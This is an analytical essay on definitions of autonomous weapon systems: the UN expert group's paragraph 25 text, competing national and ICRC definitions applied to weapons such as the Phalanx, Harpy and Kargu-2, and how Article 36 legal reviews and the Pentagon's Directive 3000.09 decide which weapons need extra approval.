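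That possibility troubled several delegations. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates, and that the exclusion ignored this. Brazil proposed an addition, which the chair turned into the words "and the moment of engagement". With those words, the exclusion would have applied only if personnel determined both the target and the moment of engagement.

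Here "and" widens the definition instead of narrowing it as usual, because an additional condition makes the exclusion harder to meet. Pakistan welcomed the addition for that reason and asked the chair to confirm that both conditions had to be met. Türkiye opposed it because the wider definition would cover loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons whose crews choose the target but not the firing moment. Nigeria objected that the words might broaden the exclusion, but they seem to narrow it.

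Singapore objected that nobody who launches a missile or torpedo at a moving target can know exactly when it will strike. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead, and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". India and Singapore pointed out that the paragraph on control measures already dealt with duration and area.

That last answer does not resolve Ireland's concern, because the measures apply only to systems inside the definition. An excluded munition would not be subject to their time limits. If it arrived over the wood six hours after the photograph, the general duties of precaution would still bind its crew, but nothing in the expert group's list would. Even a loose reference to timing, like the American wording, would have been better than none.

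The exclusion almost certainly survived. It was still in the text on 4 September, when the chair explained its second sentence for the record a few hours before the group adopted the report. Türkiye, which had insisted on keeping the exclusion in full, said at the same meeting that it was ready to join the consensus. The group may have dropped the condition on timing, since the chair did not mention one in his explanation and Türkiye had opposed it, but this evidence is weak.

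### What a system can do and what its users do with it

The chair also recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. India, for example, had wanted "designed to" in place of "can".

China had made the most detailed proposal, which would have covered only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device for lighting up the battlefield, which might in extreme circumstances hit and kill someone. He argued that an autonomous version would count as a lethal autonomous weapon if the definition depended only on capability. The chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which soldiers found very effective against tanks.

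The chair had the stronger argument. Under China's wording, a state could describe almost any munition as designed to destroy equipment, and the Harpy, which attacks radars, might never have qualified. Outsiders can test what a weapon does more easily than what its designers intended. China's example does show a drawback of the capability test, which may include devices that nobody is worried about, but subparagraph C allows states to exclude them later.

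The test also fits awkwardly with the exclusion for preselected targets, because a machine's capability stays the same from one attack to the next, but whether people have determined the target depends on the attack. For example, a crew might have a munition that can search for tanks on its own. If the crew assigns it one particular tank on Monday and sends it to find any tank in the area on Tuesday, the exclusion applies only on Monday, even though the munition's capability has not changed.

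This causes little trouble for rules on how to conduct an attack, because the crew knows which kind of attack it is making. But engineers have to follow rules on design and testing before anyone has planned an attack. The sensible reading is that a munition able to search for targets on its own must meet those design and testing rules even if its crews usually assign it a target. New Zealand took a similar position when it asked states to interpret the exclusion narrowly, so that it would not exempt systems from otherwise relevant safeguards.

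The meaning of "capable" is also uncertain when the manufacturer has built in a function but locked it. If a software key could enable the search mode in an afternoon, it would be odd to call the munition incapable of searching. If enabling it would take a year of engineering, the munition is probably not capable yet.

### "Lethal" as a property or a result

The group's mandate concerns "lethal" autonomous weapon systems, but the law of armed conflict does not use lethality as a general test. It protects civilians from injury as well as death, and their property from damage. Stop Killer Robots wants the word left out of any treaty, arguing that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon itself.

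The rolling text of May 2025 treated lethality as a characteristic, defining "lethal" as the capacity to kill a person. The chair deleted this definition in September 2025 because he thought it unnecessary. He kept a subparagraph under which a system counts as an autonomous weapon even if someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects.

The dispute returned on 31 August 2026, when the chair inserted "with lethal force" into the opening sentence. He told delegates he needed the words to get consensus. South Korea, the United States and Australia supported them. Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon attacked her as a civilian and she lost a limb but survived. Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil "physical force". Either would have excluded surveillance and jamming without limiting the definition to lethal force.

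Pakistan said the words had to describe the kind of force a system can apply, because if they described the outcome, nobody could tell whether a system was a lethal autonomous weapon until it had fired. The chair agreed that day that it would be strange to include a result in the characterisation.

The adopted wording, "in a way that results in loss of life", nevertheless describes a result, and is closer to a Russian suggestion, "with lethal consequences", than to the chair's own draft. The chair's recorded understanding resolves most of the difficulty. If "capable of" also applies to the manner of engagement, the system needs only to be able to kill. It would then still meet the definition under subparagraph B when it destroys an empty lorry or wounds someone, which would cover the case of Panama's delegate.

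If "lethal" means capable of killing, it excludes very little, because almost anything that explodes or fires a projectile can kill. The word would matter far more if a government ignored the chair's statement and read the phrase alone. That government could argue that a weapon built to attack unoccupied equipment does not engage targets in a way that results in loss of life. A treaty should say in its text that "lethal" refers to capability, rather than rely on what a chair said hours before a report was adopted without a vote.

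### Sensors and networks

Lawyers usually understand a weapon system as a weapon plus the equipment directly necessary for it to work. The older phrase "functionally integrated" was consistent with that understanding. In an example from EJIL: Talk!, a military weather station supplies data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under that phrase the station would not have been part of the weapon system.

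On 31 August the chair replaced the reference to functional integration with "operate together", and the adopted text uses "operating together". Britain had complained that functional integration had no settled definition, and the United States had objected that it was the functions that should be integrated. The chair maintained that the new words meant the same thing in simpler language, but the United Arab Emirates thought them broader and less precise.

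Sari shares that doubt. In a modern network, a drone's camera may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and a launcher in a third place may fire. An hour later, a different camera and launcher may do the same work. Engineers design a launcher to fit its missile, but the parts of such a network can come together for one attack and then separate, so people may not be able to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

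Sari adds that, read literally, the characterisation might cover a sensor merely because it can contribute to an attack. That reading seems too broad, because the adopted sentence requires the combination to be able to identify, select and engage, and a camera cannot engage anything. The United States had proposed making this explicit by referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to perform all three tasks. The more serious problem is deciding where the combination ends. If a camera, a data link and a computer are all parts of a weapon system, a state may have to include them in its legal review of the weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended that.

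Some of the definition's breadth was deliberate. Brazil and Pakistan accepted "operate together" because it covers systems whose parts are in separate units. Without those words, an army could put the sensor, computer and launcher in three vehicles and claim that none was an autonomous weapon. Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that supply information to an autonomous weapon, but the adopted wording does not clearly exclude them. A program that recommends targets to an officer is outside the definition, but the same program connected directly to a launcher becomes part of a combination that can identify, select and engage targets.

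## Narrow and broad definitions applied to real weapons

Besides the definition in paragraph 25, governments and the ICRC have written their own, and these differ so much that the same gun or munition can count as autonomous under one and not under another. Five definitions cover most of the range, from a British definition that requires a machine to understand its commander to the ICRC's, which includes landmines.

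### Five definitions and where they stand now

The British Ministry of Defence wrote the narrowest definition. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft describes an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Wyatt traces the phrase to a 2011 British definition and thinks it comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence. In 2016, British diplomats said that a fully autonomous weapon would have to understand what a commander intends to do and, "perhaps more importantly why".

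Britain has since moved away from this test in its diplomacy. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard 2022) reports that Britain adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system without abandoning its own earlier definitions, which set different requirements. In 2023 Britain co-sponsored draft treaty articles. Sari records that their preamble covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" by themselves after activation. Neither that wording nor paragraph 25, which Britain helped to draft in 2026, requires the machine to understand anything.

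China set out five traits in 2018, and has used them to describe the autonomous weapons it considers "unacceptable":

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
- No human intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

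In 2011, China's armed forces had used a much broader definition, covering any weapon that uses artificial intelligence to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The diplomats' version came out in the same month that China endorsed a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, and Wyatt treats the two together as an example of a state using a definition to gain influence. In 2026, China argued in Geneva for a test based on a weapon's main purpose. It then joined the consensus on paragraph 25, which contains neither that test nor the traits about learning and termination.

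In Directive 3000.09, the United States counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This wording dates from January 2023 and may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days and requires a review every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the revision was due by 3 September. No new version had been published by then.

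Paragraph 25 covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with deadly force when no operator intervenes. It has the widest diplomatic support of the five, but it is not binding, and the experts may still change it.

The ICRC's 2026 definition is the broadest. It covers weapons that select and engage "one or more targets without human intervention", and does not require the weapon to be lethal, to learn or to understand anything. The ICRC says it wants a definition that includes weapons already in service so that people can study what makes some of them acceptable and use the answer to judge new ones.

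### How the definitions differ in kind

Taddeo and Blanchard compared twelve definitions that states, NATO and the ICRC had put forward by 2020. Four features recur: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and what people use the weapon for. But the definitions give these features such different weight that they often describe different things. The British and Canadian definitions depend on what a machine understands. A French definition of 2016 depends on whether people can still reach the machine. It requires "a total absence of human supervision" and states that such weapons do not yet exist. The American and ICRC definitions depend on which tasks a weapon performs, so they can apply to weapons that armies already own.

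Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning. Taddeo and Blanchard consider its omission from the others a serious gap, because learning makes it harder to predict a weapon's behaviour and to say who is responsible for it. They also found that none of the twelve definitions specified which steps of targeting the machine takes over. They concluded that the variety of definitions makes it harder for states to agree on rules. In August 2020, thirty states reportedly supported a ban on autonomous weapons, but without a shared definition it was hard to tell what they wanted to ban.

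Autonomy and control are separate, since a machine may be able to carry out an attack alone while a person supervises it and can stop it. France and China, however, define autonomous weapons partly by the absence of human control. Under definitions like these, a manufacturer could take a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch, even if the weapon still chose its targets the same way.

Taddeo and Blanchard propose their own definition, which they call value-neutral. It covers machines that exist to apply force, can change their own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention, whether or not they can learn. It excludes landmines, which only react to a trigger. The definition is less neutral than they suggest. Because of the word "or", it probably covers homing missiles whose crews have already chosen the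 target, and governments that own such missiles would be unlikely to see it as neutral if a treaty used it.

### The test weapons against the five definitions

The table applies the five definitions to the seven test systems and to the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that Libyan government forces used in 2020. The SPICE-250 has two rows because its users can set different rules for it. The paragraph 25 column assumes that the exclusion for targets people have already chosen remained in the adopted text, as it almost certainly did.

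| Weapon and use | UK doctrine | China's five traits | US directive | Paragraph 25 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | In |
| HARM fired at a known radar | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Out | Out | In | In | In |
| Harpy searching an area | Out | Out | In | In | In |
| SPICE-250, assigned target only | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
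| SPICE-250, may attack a substitute | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Small drone locked on to one target | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Targeting software by itself | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Kargu-2 as reported in Libya | Out | Out | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Several of these cells are open to argument:

- **Landmine, US directive.** The words "select and engage" might stretch to a mine, but the directive exempts mines from its scope.
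- **Landmine, paragraph 25.** A pressure plate compares an object with a crude profile, which is one way of identifying it. Sari replies that a mine makes no choice between alternatives, and the expert group has left mines to the 1996 protocol.
- **Phalanx, paragraph 25.** Britain has argued that the gun does not select its targets.
- **Harpy, paragraph 25.** The munition attacks radars, but its warhead can kill the people operating them, and on the chair's reading of "capable of" that is enough.
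- **SPICE-250 with a substitute.** If the pilot has listed the other target, a person has selected it. If the bomb may attack any object of the same type, the bomb selects it.
- **Kargu-2, last three columns.** The published accounts do not establish whether an operator had chosen the targets.

The British and Chinese definitions cover none of these weapons. None of them understands a commander's intentions, as the British definition requires, and none is known to expand its own functions beyond what people expect, as the Chinese definition requires. The weapon closest to China's description is probably the landmine. It can kill, works without human control, cannot be switched off, and explodes under soldiers and civilians alike, so the only requirement it doesn't meet is the ability to learn.

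A ban based on China's definition would therefore not affect today's arsenals. It would also add little to existing law, which, as Wyatt points out, already forbids weapons that cannot discriminate. The campaign organisation Article 36 made a similar criticism of Britain's statement that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons as Britain defined them. It argued that the statement could sound progressive without restricting anything Britain might want to build.

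The American and ICRC definitions, and paragraph 25, do cover weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx, which has protected ships since 1980, and the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. Governments that have relied on these weapons for decades will naturally take "autonomous weapon" to include weapons they already own, while campaigners may use the same term for weapons that do not yet exist.

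### The Phalanx: detecting or selecting

In April 2018, Britain told the expert group that systems such as the Phalanx can detect a target using parameters their controllers specify, but cannot both detect and select one through their own reasoning. Sari explains that Britain saw detection as easy to automate and unobjectionable, which selection might not be.

This argument depends on the meaning of "select". If selecting requires reasoning, the Phalanx does not select, but neither does the Harpy or any other weapon that applies fixed rules. If selecting means picking one object over another, the Phalanx does select. It evaluates threats as well as detecting them. When two missiles approach a ship together, the gun can fire at only one at a time, and in automatic mode no person decides which one it fires at first.

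Paragraph 25 does not mention reasoning. It also covers weapons for which people have specified only the characteristics of the targets, the fact Britain relied on in 2018. The Phalanx can kill people because it fires at aircraft as well as missiles. Britain's old argument therefore has little support, although states could still agree to exclude ship defences as a class.

The definitions split differently over supervision. A sailor's ability to stop the Phalanx does not exclude it from paragraph 25 or the American definition, and the directive calls it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. China's definition does exclude the supervised gun, as Wyatt notes, because it requires that nobody be able to terminate the weapon. A 2017 Dutch definition would exclude it for much the same reason, since it covers only attacks that people cannot stop once they have launched them. Norway said in 2017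 that highly automatic weapons already in use are not "fully autonomous weapons" if they operate within tight limits of space and time, which would probably exclude the Phalanx even with nobody watching it.

Paragraph 25 might not cover one use of the gun. If the captain sees six missiles on the ship's radar and switches the Phalanx to automatic to shoot them down, the captain has arguably determined a specific group of targets, so the exclusion could apply. If the captain instead leaves the gun in automatic mode overnight, nobody has determined more than the kind of object it may shoot at. Treating the two uses differently makes some sense, because a friendly helicopter could fly into range during the night, whereas the crew already knows about the six missiles.

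### The drone that finishes its attack alone

Electronic jamming may cut off a drone pilot's signal just before impact, which is a good reason to let the drone complete its own attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, which could already pursue a selected target after losing their data link. Operators flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive.

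Suppose a Ukrainian pilot sees a tank on the screen and locks the drone on to it. The enemy then jams the signal, and the drone steers itself into the tank. A person has found the tank, judged it to be a target and chosen it, and the drone only has to keep following it. None of the five definitions counts this drone as an autonomous weapon, even though nobody can call it back once the signal is jammed.

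The classification becomes harder if the tank drives behind some trees and two tanks come out. A drone that tries to resume tracking the original tank but picks the wrong one is still a semi-autonomous weapon under the American definition, which depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage. If the drone's software instead allows it to attack any tank it finds after losing the first, the drone selects the new target itself and would probably be an autonomous weapon under both the American and ICRC definitions.

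In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision.

If an operator chose a particular row of parked aircraft and the drone picked one of them, the American definition would treat the drone as semi-autonomous, because the row is a specific target group. Paragraph 25 would probably exclude it too, since the chair said a group counts as specific when people have determined its members. The ICRC's wording has no express exception for groups, so it could be read to mean either that the drone selected an aircraft without human intervention or that the operator had already selected them all. If everything in the row is a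 military aircraft, the risk to civilians hardly differs between the two readings.

Russia's V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025, is a much clearer candidate. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. It can operate where jamming prevents radio control, and it can reportedly use artificial intelligence to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. If those reports are accurate, it belongs with the Harpy under the three broader definitions. But the battlefield objects it might match as targets would be far more varied than radar signals.

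The label "AI drone" is a poor guide to how a drone is classified. A Ukrainian drone that has locked on to one tank and a V2U that is searching for tanks may both use cameras and image recognition in their final approach. The difference is that a person chose the Ukrainian drone's particular tank before the machine took over.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, government forces used Kargu-2 drones against retreating opponents and supply convoys. A United Nations panel of experts reported a year later that the weapon had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Some analysts concluded that the drones had operated fully autonomously. Just Security reports that the manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision-strike missions in full.

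Many people have inferred more from the panel's account, as Just Security and Sari describe it, than it establishes. An attack without a data link could have happened in at least two ways. The operator might have chosen a lorry on the screen before the link ended, which would make the Kargu-2 like the small drone locked on to a tank. Or the operator might have given the drone an area and a type of target and left it to search, like the Harpy. The word "find" suggests a search, but it describes what the weapon could do rather than what happened in a particular strike.

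Sari considers a stronger claim, that the drone carried out all of target selection by itself, from discovering possible targets to validating them. Even if the panel's account were entirely true, it would not support this claim. Matching a vehicle to a stored profile takes far less information and computing power than establishing that the vehicle is a lawful target.

To settle the matter, investigators would need to know which mode the operator had chosen, what profile the drone had loaded, and whether the target was chosen before or after the link ended. Some governments may start keeping such evidence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee bill that would require American systems to keep records of target selection data and logic.

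The gaps in the evidence matter more for some definitions than for others. Paragraph 25 is mostly about capability, so a Kargu-2 with a working search mode would count as an autonomous weapon even if operators in Libya never used that mode. If operators chose every target there, the exclusion would still cover those attacks. Applying the ICRC's 2026 wording would require much more information about what the drones did, because it refers to weapons that "select" targets, not weapons that can select them.

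None of this would determine whether the strikes were lawful, because either a human pilot or a searching drone could have carried them out lawfully or unlawfully.

### Moving a weapon across the line

An army can change a weapon's category without altering its body or warhead. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. According to Just Security, they could plausibly count as autonomous weapons. The company has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. With that approval step, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon.

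The American definitions can overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if its users "intend" it to engage only what an operator has selected. An Altius with a built-in but unused search-and-attack mode would fit both definitions. Just Security resolves the conflict by treating a weapon as autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to act alone. This reading is reasonable, but it means a commander's order can change the weapon's category.

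Under paragraph 25, whether the weapon counts as autonomous depends on how the army enforces the approval step. If the software blocks every attack until an operator consents, the weapon cannot engage a target alone. If only a standing order requires that consent, the weapon can still engage a target alone, so it is autonomous by capability even if the army promises to supervise it.

A wider search area can have the same effect as a change of software. A HARM fired at one known radar is outside all five definitions. Sari notes that a missile starts to resemble the Harpy if the crew widens the release settings so that its seeker may lock on to any member of a class of targets within a search area. The missile may be physically identical in both attacks, but in the second the crew no longer knows which radar it will strike, and it may strike one they have never assessed, such as a radar beside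 a school.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force, can also change a weapon's category. A SPICE-250 bomb is semi-autonomous if its users forbid substitute targets. If a new order lets the bomb attack any similar vehicle when it cannot find its assigned target, it selects the target itself in some attacks but not in others. Its users may not know whether it will do so until it reaches the area.

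Sometimes a weapon counts as autonomous because the enemy moves. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a specific formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so the formation could be spread over a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Any tank the drones find there may not belong to the original formation.

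The commander chose a specific group, so the attack began as semi-autonomous. If the drones may now attack any tank in the area, they are choosing targets by category. Just Security asks the Pentagon to clarify such cases, because the Pentagon's directive leaves unclear how narrowly people must define a target group. One sensible rule would let the drones continue only if they can still tell that a tank came from the formation, and otherwise require them to get a new human decision or break off.

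These changes make it difficult to classify a weapon from its name or brochure. A useful classification must specify the software mode, the limits on the search and what the operator has already chosen. Outsiders rarely have this information. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 or which weapons have gone through the directive's review.

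## Which weapons face legal review and which need extra approval

A new weapon may have to pass two checks before an army can use it. In a legal review, lawyers determine whether the weapon would break the law, and they must do this for a rifle as much as for a Harpy. Some governments add a policy check for autonomous weapons alone, so their definition of "autonomous" determines which weapons need it. The best-known example is the Pentagon's senior review, which War on the Rocks, an American defence website, describes as two rounds of review beyond the checks that all weapons go through.

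### What happens in a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not mention autonomy or any other technology, so a government can't avoid a legal review by arguing that the Phalanx detects targets but does not select them.

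"New" means new to the state concerned. A state must review a munition it buys even if another army has used it for thirty years, partly because the two states may have joined different treaties. A cluster bomb may be lawful for the seller but not for a buyer that has joined the 2008 convention banning such bombs. The words "means or method" extend the duty to the way forces intend to fight, so sending a familiar missile to search a wide area for targets could need a separate review.

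Reviewers then have to answer several questions:

1. Does a treaty that binds the state ban this kind of weapon?
2. Would the weapon cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
5. Can forces use it as they plan to and still meet the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions?

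The last question matters more for autonomous weapons than for most others. Reviewers of a rifle can leave distinction to the soldier who fires it, but the Harpy does part of the target verification itself. Its crew cannot find out at launch how well it does this, so someone has to establish it beforehand.

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. So they need technical evidence and a description of the intended targets, places and users. For a Harpy, the evidence would include the contents of its signature library, its error rates in trials, and what it does when a radar stops transmitting.

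Reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes or approve it with conditions. A condition for the Harpy might limit its use to stretches of sea without neutral warships. Such a condition works only if it is included in the rules of engagement and taught in training, since the crew will probably never read the lawyers' file. Approving a weapon also doesn't make later attacks with it lawful.

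### Which states carry out reviews

Article 36 binds the more than 170 parties to the Protocol. It sets no procedure, does not require states to publish their findings and gives outsiders no power to check them. Only about twenty states have said they run regular reviews. That figure is rough because nobody keeps a register and some governments may review weapons in secret. Many parties import most of their weapons, and an importer without reviewers has to trust the manufacturer.

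The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it began reviewing weapons in 1974, three years before states adopted it. Its policy on autonomy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires a legal review whenever the armed forces intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Reviewers must consider all applicable domestic and international law. A HARM therefore needs a legal review, as a Harpy would.

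Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also obliges non-parties to review their weapons. Those who think so argue that a state must check its weapons to avoid using unlawful ones. That is a good reason to check, but it leaves each state free to decide how. The disagreement matters little in practice while American policy requires reviews, but a government can change its own policy far more easily than it can leave a treaty.

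### Why learning systems are hard to review

Reviewers need test results, and showing that errors are rare takes many tests. Suppose reviewers want to be 95 per cent confident that recognition software mistakes fewer than 1 lorry in 100 for a rocket launcher. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.01, that chance falls below 5 per cent at 299 tests, so the software would have to classify 299 lorries without a mistake. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, it would have to classify about 3,000 without a mistake.

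Computer simulation can supply thousands of tests cheaply, but reviewers then depend on how closely the simulation resembles a battlefield. The tests must also differ from one another, because three hundred pictures of the same clean lorry in a desert reveal little about how the weapon would respond to a muddy one under camouflage netting. The directive requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change their behaviour to defeat the weapon, but testers can only guess at some of those changes.

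Learned software can also fail in ways that an average error rate doesn't show. Gunners know the pattern in which an artillery piece scatters its shells around the aiming point, but recognition software might identify a thousand vehicles correctly and then fail whenever a roof rack casts a certain shadow. Reviewers need to know which objects the software gets wrong as well as how often, since mistaking a bus for a target is far worse than mistaking scrap metal for one. The directive requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", but it gives no method for finding all of it.

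Modifying a weapon after its review causes a different problem, because reviewers approve a particular version. If engineers retrain the software a month later, the 299 tests apply only to the old version. A full legal review of every software patch would overwhelm the lawyers, but without any further review, small changes could gradually turn an approved weapon into a different one. A sensible rule would require a new review when an update changes the target profiles, the match threshold, the expected surroundings or the error rates.

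After the first round of operational testing, the directive requires tests of further changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, and the Pentagon's testing director can order extra tests for each new mode of operation. The directive also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms. Rapid reprogramming makes it easier to correct a dangerous fault, but each correction makes the earlier test results less relevant.

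A weapon that keeps learning after its release has no finished version to review. Reviewers could approve it only if fixed limits, such as a locked list of target types and a set search area, would keep its use lawful whatever it learned. It is hard to see what those limits would be for most places where civilians live.

### Sensors that belong to a network

Reviewers also have to decide what counts as part of a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, software that combines data from several sensors and selects targets is part of a weapon even if the missile is on a lorry many miles away.

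This boundary has a limited effect on legal review. If a launcher fires at whatever a distant camera identifies, reviewers need the camera's error rate whether they call the camera part of the weapon or treat it as evidence about the launcher. A harder problem is that operators may later connect a different camera. Reviewers could set a minimum standard for any sensor that sends data to the launcher and test the weakest combination that meets it.

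The boundary matters more for the Pentagon's extra approval, because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. Officials could classify a launcher separately from the software that selects its targets, so that neither counted as an autonomous weapon. Counting the whole kill chain as a weapon would close this gap, but reviewers would then have to examine a large part of an army's computer network.

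### What the Pentagon's directive covers

The directive binds the whole department, including the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. Michael Horowitz, the official then in charge of the policy, said cyber capabilities were excluded because other policies already govern them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

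Every weapon the directive covers, including semi-autonomous ones, must allow people to exercise appropriate levels of judgement and must pass realistic tests. It must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected and decide when to fire, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole model of tank. The category also includes missiles that lock on after launch, if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification of these missiles therefore depends partly on how well crews follow their training.

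### The two senior reviews

Autonomous weapons that do not qualify for an exemption need approval before formal development, when a programme moves from early technology work to full engineering, and again before fielding, when forces receive the weapon for operational use. At each stage, two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must all approve.

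| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations of the equipment, training and procedures confirm it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
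| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Correcting faults | No separate requirement | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, but the fielding checklist does not repeat this requirement. The directive requires both reviews only for weapons that the department will develop and then field, so a weapon bought ready-made might face only the fielding checklist. The full legal review and the general testing rules should still cover these risks, but the directive could easily have included the requirement in both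 lists.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's aims, and states that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk. This is realistic, since any weapon that fires will make some mistakes, but it leaves the officials to decide how many to accept.

A variant of an approved weapon needs new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much from the original's that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

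### The exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend installations with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for people to respond by hand, and a saturation attack involves too many threats for them to handle.
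- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
- Autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only attacks on materiel (equipment). The text does not distinguish between crewed and uncrewed equipment, so a gun that shoots down crewed aircraft can still qualify. "Supervised" means the design lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

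The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the hardest to justify. It applies even without a time-critical or saturation attack, and the vehicles have nobody on board to protect. A supervised weapon escorting an uncrewed boat could therefore be exempt from senior review even if its operators had minutes to choose each target themselves.

When there is an urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the US deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The waiver can remove the review's approvals and checklists, but not the general rules on testing and human judgement or the separate requirement for a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

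### Four weapons and where the directive sends them

Suppose one of the American armed services wanted to develop each of four weapons from scratch. All of them would need a legal review.

| Weapon | Does the directive apply? | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | No | None | No, because the directive leaves out mines |
| HARM fired at a known radar | Yes | Semi-autonomous | No, because an operator has selected the radar |
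| Phalanx defending a crewed ship | Yes | Supervised autonomous | No, because it defends people against fast attacks |
| Harpy searching an area | Yes | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

Only the Harpy needs senior review, although the landmine probably endangers civilians more. The directive's categories are therefore an imperfect guide to risk. Other American policies address the danger from landmines, as do the mine treaties for states that have joined them.

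The Harpy attacks equipment, as the Phalanx does, but it goes out to search for targets instead of defending something nearby. Adding a data link so that an operator could supervise it would not exempt it from extra approval, because the exemptions for supervised weapons apply only to defence.

Whether the HARM and the Phalanx are exempt depends on how they are used. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A crew would need that approval to widen a HARM's release settings and send it to look for any radar in a region, as would a commander who wanted to mount a Phalanx on a lorry and drive it forward to hunt enemy vehicles.

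### Whether any weapon has gone through senior review

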